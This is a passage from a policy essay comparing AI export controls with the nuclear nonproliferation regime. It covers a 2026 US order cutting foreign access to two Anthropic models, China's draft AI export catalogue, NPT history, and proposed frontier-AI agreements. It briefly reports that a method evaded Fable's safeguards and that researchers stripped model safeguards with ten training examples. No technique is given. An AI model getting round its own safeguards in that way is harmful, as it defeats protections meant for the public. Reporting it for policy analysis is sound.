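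Mayer Brown suggests that the department could instead publish a temporary entry on its control list with technical thresholds for the models that worry it, which would fit the law better. Any developer could then see whether its next model would need a licence. The June letter, by contrast, named two products of one company, so a rival could go on selling an equally capable model to anyone.

### Anthropic's objections

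Anthropic complied and published its objections the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. From what officials had told it, the reported method was narrow and exposed only capabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also had. It added that no company can yet block every such method, so the same standard would prevent the release of nearly all new frontier models. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set by law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

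The comparison with GPT-5.5 would be a strong objection if it were right, but outsiders mostly had to rely on Anthropic's account. The company also had a lot of money at stake, because it had just filed for a stock market listing. The argument about standards doesn't depend on the facts of this method. If every model has some weakness and any weakness justifies a recall, the government can recall any model it likes. Officials could reply that a weakness matters more in Fable than in other models because of the capabilities its safeguards restrict. Anthropic had itself argued in April that Mythos was too dangerous for general release.

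Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted by Kahn, made this point more harshly, writing that "they wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand." Girnus also compared the order with American controls on encryption software in the 1990s, which generally failed. The comparison better fits models with public weights. Foreign programmers could write their own encryption from published mathematics, and anyone with a copy could share it. Foreign users of Fable 5 had no copy to share, and Anthropic could enforce the order by turning off the service.

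Anthropic objected to the evidence, standard and procedure behind the order, but not to its treating foreigners worse than Americans. The same objections would have applied if the government had barred Americans too. This is understandable for a company arguing with its own government, but it left others to complain about unequal access.

### Security or a quarrel with one company?

Some American observers thought the Trump administration was punishing Anthropic. In February the president had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models because it would not let the Pentagon use them for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", a designation Anthropic is challenging in court. Officials had also publicly attacked the company and its executives.

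There is better evidence that the security concern was real. An American company had reportedly raised it with senior officials, so they did not have to invent it. On 26 June another AI developer limited the launch of its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request, although it had no comparable quarrel with the White House to explain the request. On 2 June, ten days before the order, the administration had also set up a voluntary scheme for cooperation on new frontier models.

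The quarrel may still explain why Anthropic got an order while the other developer got a request. Politico, cited by Bove, reported that Anthropic had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily. A company on better terms with the administration might have agreed to a quiet delay that foreign users would never have heard about.

The foreign-policy logic is harder to follow. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy in the same administration, called the order "cartoonish". He pointed out that officials who wanted to sell advanced AI chips to China were now banning Britain from using the best American models. The department had relaxed its policy on some chips for China that January. A government can sell older chips to a rival and withhold a dangerous model without contradicting itself, but it is hard to see what danger British users posed that Chinese chip buyers did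 not.

### What the order meant for other countries

On paper, the June order was the most unequal rule in any of the cases so far. It put only the United States in the upper tier, where the NPT has five states, and put every other country in the lower one, treating Britain and Japan the same as Iran. Countries in the lower tier could not improve their position by signing an agreement, accepting inspections or joining a group.

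In practice, the inequality was much smaller. Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone, so Americans could not use them for the first two weeks either. Foreign organisations were worse off than American ones only between 26 and 30 June, when the chosen American partners had Mythos 5 back. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days before the order, so few businesses anywhere could have come to depend on it.

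The speed of the cut-off mattered more than its length. After Russia withdrew its cryogenic technology in 1993, India still got finished engines, which nobody could take back. A company that uses a hosted model has no copy of it and can lose the service between one request and the next. A foreign hospital or bank that builds its systems around such a model now has to allow for that risk, even if the US government never sends another letter.

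Telecomlive's *US just treated an AI model like a missile*, a column in the Indian trade press, soon compared the order to older controls on missile guidance systems and cryptographic hardware. The column is right that Washington used the same body of law. The likely damage is less comparable, since the curbs on India's rockets lasted for decades and those on Fable lasted eighteen days. The comparison is also a columnist's view and does not commit the Indian government.

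The government's interest has been more practical, and its IT ministry has pursued its own capability to test models. This would let India judge a foreign model's risks without relying on the developer or on Washington, but it would help less in securing access. Britain has one of the world's best-known government testing bodies, which had worked on Fable's safeguards before the launch, yet the order contained no exception for it. A state also cannot test a closed model unless the developer gives it access.

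Gary Marcus, an American critic of the AI industry, expected the order to drive Chinese-born researchers at American companies back to China. If he was right, the order would have strengthened the rival the United States most wanted to hold back. But an order that lasted eighteen days is unlikely to have made many researchers leave by itself, and the exemption of 26 June let Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again before the general ban ended.

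### China's open models as an alternative

A government worried about being cut off can look for models whose weights are public. Anyone with enough chips can download such a model and run it on their own hardware, and the developer cannot switch it off. By the summer of 2026, the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot were offering such models at lower prices than the closed American ones.

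China's leader, Xi Jinping, encouraged the idea at an AI conference in Shanghai on 17 July, when he called for "open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Many listeners took this as a promise that China would keep releasing open-weight models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi turned next to security and control. Chinese policy routinely gives openness and security equal weight, and Webster thought in August that the government had not yet decided how to balance them.

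TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* describes reports from July that Chinese officials were already consulting companies about export controls on models, and that people in the industry had warned the officials about the effects of tighter rules. Chinese developers had good reason to worry, since they had won users abroad partly by letting people download and adapt their models.

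### Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries published a draft, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (Announcement No. 48), that would add 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, AI agents and computing clusters, and the rest are in biomedicine and solar power. Exporting model weights above set technical thresholds would require a licence.

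The draft catalogue prohibits companies from exporting 14 of its 40 technologies and restricts the other 26, which they may export with a licence. The prohibited items include systems that write malicious code, and Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also lists the core technology of models trained on sensitive state data. AI tools that help people find software flaws would be restricted, so both governments were worried about the same ability, four months apart.

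China's Ministry of Commerce explained the AI rules in answers to journalists, published by ifeng as *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The main test is whether a restricted technology moves from China to another country. A Chinese company therefore needs a licence to install a restricted model on a customer's computers in Jakarta, but not if the customer uses the same model over the internet while it runs in China. The June order in the United States did not distinguish between these two cases.

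| | US order, June 2026 | Chinese draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | A letter to one company | A change to a public list, with a month for comments |
| Coverage | Two named models | 23 AI technologies, most with technical thresholds |
| Foreigners using a model over the internet | Licence needed | Outside the rule |
| Running a model on computers abroad | Licence needed | Licence needed, but automatic in lower-risk cases |
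| Easier terms | "Trusted partners", from 26 June | Members of the World AI Cooperation Organization |

China's approach follows established export law more closely, because it controls the transfer of technology but not the sale of services. It also suits China commercially, since foreign customers could keep paying to use Chinese models over the internet but would find it harder to obtain a copy they could run without the Chinese company. A government that wants independence needs such a copy more than it needs online access.

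The draft is more lenient on public releases. It excludes anything that companies have already released openly or described in academic papers. New open releases of restricted AI technology would get automatic licences, which the ministry expects to issue almost as soon as a company applies. Automatic licences would also cover Chinese companies' own data centres abroad and joint research that uses foreign resources.

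A government that grants licences automatically can stop granting them. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply, though it is not doing so now. This seems right. Nobody can recall weights that are already on thousands of foreign computers, so Beijing could withhold only future models. An Indian company that has built its products on this year's Chinese model could keep using it, but the model would fall behind competing models within months.

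The comment period for the revised catalogue closed on 15 November. Until the catalogue takes effect, exporters of any technology on the draft list must register before they transfer it, license it for use abroad or let a foreign owner take control of it. This temporary requirement began on 16 October and also covers exports already under way. Exporters must report who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at what price, but they do not have to wait for approval. The announcement does not mention open releases among the cases that need registering, but an open release comes with a licence that lets people abroad use the model, so a cautious company might register one anyway.

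### Does the Chinese draft discriminate?

The ministry called the revision routine and said that it was not aimed at any country. It added that other major economies control the same technologies, the argument that suppliers have used against developing countries since the 1970s. Like every supplier, China believes that its own restrictions are not undue. If that is correct, they are compatible with its UN resolutions against "undue" restrictions.

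China has used the catalogue against a particular country before. In August 2020, two weeks after President Trump ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell its American business, China added algorithms that recommend videos. The entry named no country either, but it gave Beijing a say in the sale. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) treats the new draft as part of the same contest with Washington.

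The draft also favours members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China proposed in 2025. The ministry promised "more convenience and support" for exports between members when these serve training, shared technology or joint rule-making. It presents this as help for developing countries, many of which could use it. Whether the preference creates a second tier depends on who can join. If any state may join on the same terms, it is close to a criteria-based rule, though a government would still have to join a Chinese-led body to benefit. If existing members can block a candidate, the organisation will work much like the supplier groups that China's partners have complained about for fifty years.

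## Did the charge of discrimination change who took part?

The American order of June 2026 and the Chinese draft of October are too recent to show whether unequal access to AI models changes what governments do. Governments have had decades to respond to the nuclear and missile regimes.

| State and rule | What it could not have | Its objection | Another motive | What it did | What changed its position |
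|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, NPT | Lawful nuclear weapons | Unequal duties | China's bomb, status | Stayed out, tested | Nothing, though suppliers exempted it in 2008 |
| India, missile controls | Know-how for a rocket engine | A rule for poor countries only | Its own missiles | Built the engine | American backing; joined in 2016 |
| Argentina, NPT | Peaceful nuclear explosives | Disarms the disarmed | Plants free of inspection | Stayed out until 1995 | Shared inspections, closer ties with Washington |
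| Brazil, NPT | Peaceful nuclear explosives | Freezes world power | Secret military work | Stayed out until 1998 | Civilian control, shared inspections, need for suppliers |
| Brazil, Additional Protocol | An equal inspection burden | Nuclear powers have not disarmed | Submarine and centrifuge secrets | Refuses | Nothing so far |
| Egypt, Additional Protocol | Inspection of Israel | Israel is outside the NPT | Bargaining power | Refuses | Nothing so far |
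| Pakistan, nuclear trade | The exemption India got | A discriminatory exemption | Less bomb material than India | Blocks talks on a production ban | Nothing so far |
| Malaysia, chip controls | Chips without a licence | Asks for clarity, not equality | Its data-centre industry | Complies | No change to explain |

Only India went from complaining about the NPT to permanently refusing to join it. Brazil and Egypt joined the treaty and now refuse the extra inspections it does not require. Governments that moved from refusing to taking part had usually gained something for themselves, such as Argentina's and Brazil's share in running their own inspections. No government in the table won a change to the two classes of state.

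What these governments stood to lose by refusing predicts their behavior better than how strong their language was. Egypt loses nothing by refusing the Protocol and has refused it for 29 years. Malaysia, which could lose an industry by defying the chip rule, complies with it. But these are mostly states that complained, so their behavior is not evidence of how often a complaint leads to refusal.

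### Why nearly every state joined the NPT

The NPT has 191 parties, of which five are nuclear-weapon states and 186 are not. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan are the only UN members that have never joined. The total still includes North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003, because the other parties have never settled whether it legally left.

Objecting to the treaty in 1968 was a very poor predictor of staying outside it. Of the 25 governments that voted against it or abstained in the General Assembly, all but India later joined. Israel and Pakistan, which have never joined, both voted in favour.

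*Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2013), an essay by the American political scientist Nina Tannenwald, offers an explanation for why unequal rules do not always drive states away. She argues that states will tolerate an unequal rule if it has a principled basis and they expect the inequality to end. In her view, the NPT was supposed to lead to nuclear disarmament but has instead become a way of managing a world with nuclear weapons for the benefit of the nuclear powers.

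The treaty's indefinite extension in 1995 should have tested this, because it removed the end date. No state left over it, and Brazil and Cuba joined afterwards. But the test was imperfect, because many governments could still believe in 1995 that the inequality was temporary. Thomas Graham led the American effort to win the extension. *Nearing a Fork in the Road* (Graham and Shaw, 1998) describes a package that also included disarmament principles and stronger reviews. It quotes the conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala, as saying that the extension was not "a carte blanche" for the nuclear powers to keep their monopoly.

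The treaty's defenders give a simpler explanation, that each state gains from its neighbours' promise not to build the bomb. *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!* (2026), a paper from the German foreign policy institute SWP, says that promise matters more to defence policy than the promises about disarmament and nuclear energy, which dominate the speeches. The explanation does not fit Tanzania well, since its neighbours were in no position to build a bomb, but membership required so little of Tanzania that joining is weak evidence of what it thought about fairness.

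### Pressure, sanctions and collusion

The United States also worked hard to get other states to join. In *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022), Rebecca Davis Gibbons uses statistical tests of how readily states took on nonproliferation commitments, along with case studies of countries including Indonesia and Egypt. She finds that states closely tied to the American-led order joined with little persuasion, while Washington had to offer others rewards or pressure them. But a state with close ties to the United States often has its military protection as well, and so has less need of a bomb even if nobody presses it to join.

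Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) uses data on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, a data set of American sanctions, and the histories of the South Korean and Taiwanese weapons programmes. Miller finds that states that depended on the United States were much less likely to start a programme after American law made the threat of sanctions credible in the late 1970s. Sanctions rarely stopped a programme already under way, because the only governments still trying by then had little to lose from them.

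Miller's argument explains why sanctions look useless if one counts only the cases where Washington imposed them. It also fits Argentina and Brazil, which already had sensitive nuclear programmes when the 1978 law cut them off, and carried on. However, nobody can observe a programme that a government decided not to start, and NPT membership was growing in the same years, so it is hard to know how much of the restraint was due to sanctions.

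Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that the nonproliferation treaty needed both coercion and a bargain. The superpowers had learned early on that new nuclear states disrupted their alliances, so they worked together to punish states that stayed out or cheated. They could do this only because most states complied voluntarily in return for the treaty's benefits. Coe and Vaynman found support for this theory in data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. They conclude that the regime has substantially reduced proliferation.

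Pakistan fits this theory poorly, because the United States tolerated its weapons programme for most of the 1980s while it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. The theory still suggests how resentment could matter, even if it rarely keeps a state out of a regime. If enforcement is practical only while most states comply willingly, each government that stops makes it harder to coerce the rest.

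These explanations would matter less if members ignored the treaty after joining. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu examined whether membership affects what states do. States with no interest in nuclear weapons are the most likely to sign, so simply comparing members with non-members would overstate the treaty's effect. Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to account for this by estimating each state's intentions from its record on other treaties, and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

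Intentions are hard to measure, and very few states remain outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) for comparison. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, published by the Washington research centre CSIS, counts 13 quantitative studies with mixed results and considers whether statistics can measure the treaty's effect at all. A companion article, *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, notes that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. That is true of North Korea only in a narrow sense, because it tested its first bomb after announcing its withdrawal but had separated plutonium while it was a member.

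None of this research measures resentment directly. An experiment could do so by describing the same inspection duty to two groups of officials, telling one that it binds every state and the other that it binds only non-nuclear states, and comparing how many in each group would accept it. Survey experiments on nuclear weapons have mostly been about their use.

### How members use the complaint to block stronger rules

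The charge of discrimination has done more to block new obligations than to keep states out. Tannenwald writes that states that support the NPT have been reluctant to accept measures such as stronger safeguards, tighter terms for leaving the treaty and shared control of fuel production. Some critics call the complaint a "cynical rationalization" for wanting dangerous technology. She replies that governments with no interest in nuclear weapons make it too.

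Tannenwald's reply refutes the idea that every government complaining of discrimination wants a bomb. But she relies mostly on what diplomats say, and a government trying to protect its centrifuge secrets would also rather talk about fairness. She accepts that security and economic interests play some part.

Better evidence comes from states with nothing to protect. South Africa and Indonesia have both brought the Additional Protocol into force, so making it compulsory would impose no new burden on them. Yet both belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, which insists that the Protocol stay voluntary. They may simply be supporting Brazil and Egypt, but the group has united around the grievance about discrimination.

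Pakistan has used the complaint more effectively than anyone else. At the UN's Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus, it has blocked negotiations on a treaty to end production of material for bombs. A Pakistani delegate quoted by Tannenwald blamed the "discriminatory waiver" that nuclear suppliers gave India in 2008, and said it would widen the gap between the two countries' stocks, which a ban on production would then make permanent. In May 2009, eight months after the exemption, Pakistan agreed to a work programme that included these talks, but then changed its mind. The gap was probably its main reason for blocking the talks, but the exemption gave it an argument that the suppliers found hard to answer.

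Allies of the United States complain too. South Korea wanted to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel, and resented that Washington let Japan do both. In 2013 the two governments put off a new nuclear agreement because they could not agree on this, and a leading newspaper in Seoul called the American negotiator the "non-proliferation Taliban". According to SWP, the United States now allows South Korea to enrich and reprocess for civilian purposes. South Korea stayed in the NPT throughout, and won this concession privately from Washington without any change to the rules for other countries.

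If unfairness holds states back from cooperating, they should cooperate more when the nuclear powers disarm. Jeffrey Knopf compared arguments and cases in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation* (2012) and concluded that there is probably a link, but a modest one that other motives often outweigh. His method cannot measure the size of the effect. Matthew Kroenig's statistical study, *US Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2016), found no link between the size of the American arsenal and other states' weapons programmes, sensitive nuclear exports or Security Council votes on proliferation.

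Kroenig's result is a real problem for the claim that disarmament would persuade states not to build bombs. It is less relevant to inspections, since the Security Council does not vote on whether Brazil should sign the Protocol. Arsenal size may also be the wrong measure. Tannenwald thinks that, besides the number of warheads, it matters whether states show they intend to give up the weapons eventually, for example by ratifying the test-ban treaty.

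Christopher Ford, the former American official who proposed changing the missile rules, rejects the argument from fairness. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Is "It's Not Fair" a Childish Response to Being Denied Nuclear Weapons?* quotes him as calling an unfair outcome that prevents nuclear horrors "a perfectly good solution". He may well be right about what states ought to accept, but the IAEA needs Brazil's consent to inspect its workshops, and Brazil can withhold it whether or not its reasons are good.

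### The review conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026

In 2026 the NPT's parties failed to agree at a third review conference in a row, which had never happened before. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, finds that each conference deadlocked over a single regional issue: a weapons-free zone in the Middle East, then Ukraine, then Iran.

Of these disputes, only the one in 2015 came mainly from a long-standing charge of discrimination, Egypt's complaint about Israel. In 1995 and 2010 the parties had reached agreement after promising progress on the zone, and Tannenwald doubts they would have done so otherwise. After the conference planned for 2012 failed to meet, Egypt walked out of a preparatory meeting in April 2013, and its ambassador complained of "outcomes that do not get implemented". In 2015 the United States, supported by Britain and Canada, rejected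 the terms for a new conference on the zone. The other parties had twice won Egypt's agreement with a promise, and breaking it made a third agreement much harder to get.

Iran's complaint in 2026 was narrower. The disputed sentence named only Iran, although the ban it described already applies to every non-nuclear-weapon state in the treaty. Supporters of the sentence could answer that the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations.

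The 2026 drafts also show how much the lower tier was prepared to give up. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what was removed between the first draft and the last, including criticism of growing arsenals and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not mean possessing the weapons indefinitely. Dhanapala had made almost the same point about extension in 1995. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026), by an academic who attended the conference, adds that an earlier draft had required the nuclear powers to discuss their progress in open session in every review cycle. The last version asked for only one such discussion, in private.

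Many non-nuclear states blamed these cuts on lobbying by the nuclear powers. According to SWP, many of them were still ready to accept the text because they preferred a weak document to another failure. This is strong evidence that they value the treaty more than they resent it. But Elbahtimy noticed widespread indifference to the final draft among the treaty's traditional supporters, so they may be losing patience.

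The nuclear powers themselves did much of the blocking. In all three years, one of the five was a party to the final dispute. In 2026 the United States then proposed adopting the section on improving the review process as a separate decision, but Russia, China and Iran also blocked that, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

Experts disagree about how much the failures matter. SWP thinks the growing inequality polarises debate but does not threaten the treaty's survival, and sees greater danger in Russian and Chinese aggression and fading American leadership. It points out that the states now debating whether they need nuclear weapons are mostly American allies, such as Poland and South Korea, not the loudest critics of the treaty's inequality. Elbahtimy thinks a treaty depends on its members' continued political support,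 and that three failures have weakened this treaty.

SWP's argument is stronger on membership, because fear of Russia or North Korea explains these debates much better than resentment does. Elbahtimy's worry applies more to new commitments. The parties have not agreed on a substantive final document since 2010, and the next review conference is due in 2031.

### Does denial slow a programme or make it self-reliant?

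Denying technology to a state has often both delayed its work and led it to develop its own version. India probably lost about ten years on its cryogenic engine, but then had an engine that no supplier could withhold. Brazil and Argentina developed uranium enrichment partly because the United States had cut them off. But Brazil also lost suppliers for its satellite launcher and never built a working replacement. Such failures get less attention than successes like India's, so people who argue from famous examples will overestimate how often denial leads to self-reliance.

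Goswami argues that the outcome depends mainly on whether the suppliers control the supply chain and whether they cooperate. Nuclear controls meet both conditions, in Goswami's view, and are the most effective. Controls on supercomputers had a tight supply chain but weak cooperation, those on biotechnology had the reverse, and the encryption controls of the 1990s met neither condition. Goswami sorted these examples by judgement and did not count results. Ranking nuclear controls among the most effective is also odd, since India, Pakistan and North Korea all built bombs despite them.

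Statistical work gives some support to the suppliers. Kroenig found in *Importing the Bomb* (2009) that states receiving sensitive nuclear help, such as an enrichment plant or a weapon design, were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. This suggests that withholding such help makes acquisition less likely, though some of those states wanted the help because they were already determined to build a bomb.

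The value of a delay depends on what happens during it. Brazil's and Argentina's nuclear programmes moved slowly enough for civilian presidents to take office and open the plants to inspection before either country had a weapon. India's programme worked under restrictions from 1974 to 2008, but the delay brought no such change of policy. Suppliers cannot know in advance whether a delay will bring one. They are also least likely to have lasting success against countries with money, engineers and another seller, which include many of the countries they worry about most.

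## Proposed agreements on who may hold frontier AI, tested against these cases

No governments have yet negotiated an agreement on who may hold frontier AI. Researchers have drafted several, and most borrow from the nuclear regime, including parts that India, Brazil and Egypt objected to.

### Chips in return for inspection

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) copies the NPT most closely. Under its "Secure Chips Agreement", the states that make advanced chips and chip-making machines (the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea) would sell large quantities only to approved countries. A new International AI Agency would check whether a country met its safeguards. To pass, a government would have to regulate its frontier developers and track its chips, and in time might have to let auditors into its data centres.

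The upper tier would therefore be open to any state that passed. Other states could still buy ordinary chips and small numbers of advanced ones, and could ask for a new assessment once they had fixed their faults. This is fairer than the NPT's 1967 cut-off. But Belfield leaves the reassessment to the participating states, so a country that had met every requirement might still depend on the exporters' goodwill, as India does in the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). Belfield also expects the agency to consist of American allies, without China, and accepts that critics could call the result an "unfair divide".

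*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes one way to share decisions, based on the IAEA's board. Thirteen of the board's 35 seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology, and the agency's members elect the other 22, taking regional balance into account. An AI agency with a similar board would give most of the votes to states outside the leading group, which no supplier group has ever done. The United States and China would probably resist it for that reason.

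### One ceiling for everyone

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a ban on building AI much smarter than humans until researchers know how to control it. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes such an AI could wipe out humanity. Their draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and would require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored building.

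These limits would bind the United States and China as well, so all members would have the same duties. Decision-making would still have two tiers, because the two powers would form the first executive council, which could later admit other states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development". Members would get access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, while states that stayed out would face export controls and possibly sanctions.

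The AI draft roughly resembles the NPT as India proposed to amend it in 1967, which would have stopped all countries from producing nuclear weapons but left existing arsenals alone. Under the draft, companies could keep using models they had already trained above the ceiling, but nobody else could lawfully train an equal. India would probably find the draft easier to accept than the NPT, though it would still leave China ahead.

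The limits on research could cause more trouble. Better methods let developers do more with the same computing power, so Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that advances frontier AI. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes what this would involve, including keeping today's best algorithms and training data secret. The NPT at least promised its lower tier the "fullest possible exchange" of scientific information. An Indian university would get no such promise under this proposal, and the leading companies would keep what they already knew.

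In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers how such an agreement might end, assuming that NATO's members and China have signed one that sets a ceiling on training. Finke surveyed arms control and environmental treaties, including the NPT, and found none that set criteria for its own end. The paper recommends a fixed first period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the ceiling. A state could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, about as long as the fastest builders have taken to build a frontier data centre.

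A fixed period would give the lower tier a date on which to demand something in return, which the NPT's lower tier lost in 1995. Finke concedes that developers might spend the period preparing to race when it ended. The bigger problem for India, Brazil, Egypt and Argentina is that other governments would decide when the ceiling rose in this scenario, since none of the four belongs to NATO. The conditions for raising it might also be hard to judge. One that Scher and colleagues suggest is an "established consensus" that methods for controlling superintelligence work, but any government that wanted to keep the ceiling could find an expert who disagreed.

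### Rogue actors and the case for open models

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) worry less about which states hold frontier AI than about terrorists and rogue regimes acquiring it. The nonproliferation part of their plan would secure chips, model weights and the safeguards built into AI systems. They think a company could not plausibly protect its weights from a superpower, so they rely on deterrence between superpowers, each able to sabotage the other's AI projects. The upper tier is in effect whoever can already build frontier models. The plan barely specifies what a country like Egypt could hold, how it could move up or who would decide.

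Hendrycks and colleagues also propose a red line against publishing the weights of any model with an expert virologist's skills. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) that restricting open models may make the world less safe. The argument starts from the position of countries like Brazil. Only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing power. Most countries can't train a large model, so downloading one is their main way to get AI that they control. If governments block those downloads, Gomes expects users to turn to smuggled chips, unapproved tools and foreign providers that nobody inspects. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) puts the complaint more strongly, calling the result "enforced technological underdevelopment" for poorer countries.

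An objection to releasing weights publicly is that nobody can recall them afterwards. Gomes accepts that users can strip out a model's safeguards, and cites researchers who did it with ten training examples for under 20 cents. The researchers also did this to a closed model, through its developer's own customisation service, and Gomes takes this as evidence that closing models doesn't solve the problem. But a developer that keeps its model closed can still shut down the service.

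Which side is right depends on the model. Gomes's evidence shows that people evade restrictions, but not that evasion does more harm than open release would. For a model that translates court documents, the harm from release is small and Gomes has the better case. For one that could guide an amateur through making a virus, a single bad user might be enough to cause serious harm, and the red line looks sensible. Gomes would rather build controls into the chips, under a body like the IAEA. That might work, but whoever ran those controls would become the new upper tier.

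### Where the nuclear comparison fails

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect and changes quickly. Hatz answers that the failures in nuclear history still hold lessons. In 1946, for example, the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, which it saw as a way to preserve the American lead. This is a fair reason to study the history, but it doesn't show that the NPT's mechanisms would suit AI.

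The most basic difference between uranium and a model's weights is that weights can be copied. Argentine and Brazilian inspectors can add up the uranium in a plant and notice if some is missing, but a thief who copies weights leaves the original in place, so a count would not reveal the theft. AI inspectors would have to check chips, locks and access records instead, and from these they could conclude only that theft was unlikely.

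A developer can also let foreigners use a model without handing it over. Similarly, the nuclear powers offered in the 1960s to carry out peaceful nuclear explosions for other countries for a fee. Hosted AI is a far more useful service than that would have been, and it leaves countries in the lower tier much better off. It is also easier to withdraw, as the American order of June 2026 showed.

The suppliers of frontier AI are private companies. Anthropic decided by itself which organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview, and a government left off the list had no treaty to appeal to. Companies also publish the weights of powerful models. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model was as good at hacking as the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. A country refused a closed model today can therefore download something similar within a year,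 as long as Chinese companies keep releasing open-weight models. India, by comparison, first successfully flew its own cryogenic rocket engine in 2014, about twenty years after Russia withdrew the technology.

AI is easier to control in one respect. Belfield notes that each dual-use item on the NSG's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company.

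### A threshold that moves

Uranium enriched to 90 percent will make a bomb in any decade, but an AI threshold based on computing power becomes outdated as developers find ways to get the same ability with less. If the computing power needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, a result that first took *C* operations takes *C*/*g*^*t* operations after *t* years.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put *g* at about 6 in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. At that rate, a result that needed 10^26 operations would need 10^26/36, or about 2.8 × 10^24, two years later. Their estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 1 to 50, because they could measure the effect of extra computing power in only three families of models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6, and Scher and colleagues use 3. The last column of the table assumes that the chips run at 40 percent of their top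 speed.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after two years | H100 chips needed to do them in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 49,000 |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 5,400 |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1,350 |
| 50 times | 4 × 10^22 | 20 |

With a sixfold gain, a project that needed a giant data centre in 2025 would need about 1,350 chips in 2027. The American rule of January 2025 would have let any buyer in a middle-tier country order more than that each year without the chips counting toward the country's cap.

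New evidence suggests that a threshold of 10^26 operations is already out of date. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 operations to train. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Anthropic has recommended a regulatory threshold of 10^25 since June. The American control on model weights, set at 10^26 in January 2025, would have missed most of that year's Claude models if it had lasted. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, calls Anthropic's figures "really bad news" for agreements that depend on monitoring computing power. A reply points out that the largest Claude models may still have exceeded 10^26.

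Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. Belfield describes thresholds that rise so that they always cover only the few largest projects. That keeps the burden small, but it lets dangerous abilities spread to everyone once smaller projects can achieve them. If the aim is to contain a particular ability, such as designing a virus, the threshold has to fall, and each time it falls it covers more companies in more countries.

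*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes that an expert panel lower the threshold whenever a model reaches a given test score with less computing power than before. This is a sensible way to keep the rule accurate, but it would also let the panel bring a country's companies under the rule when they had changed nothing, so the choice of experts would matter as much as the original threshold.

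Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. A more efficient model would reach such a limit sooner, so gains in efficiency would not weaken the limit. But as Kaplan points out, loss does not reflect the second stage, in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

### One rule applied to four countries

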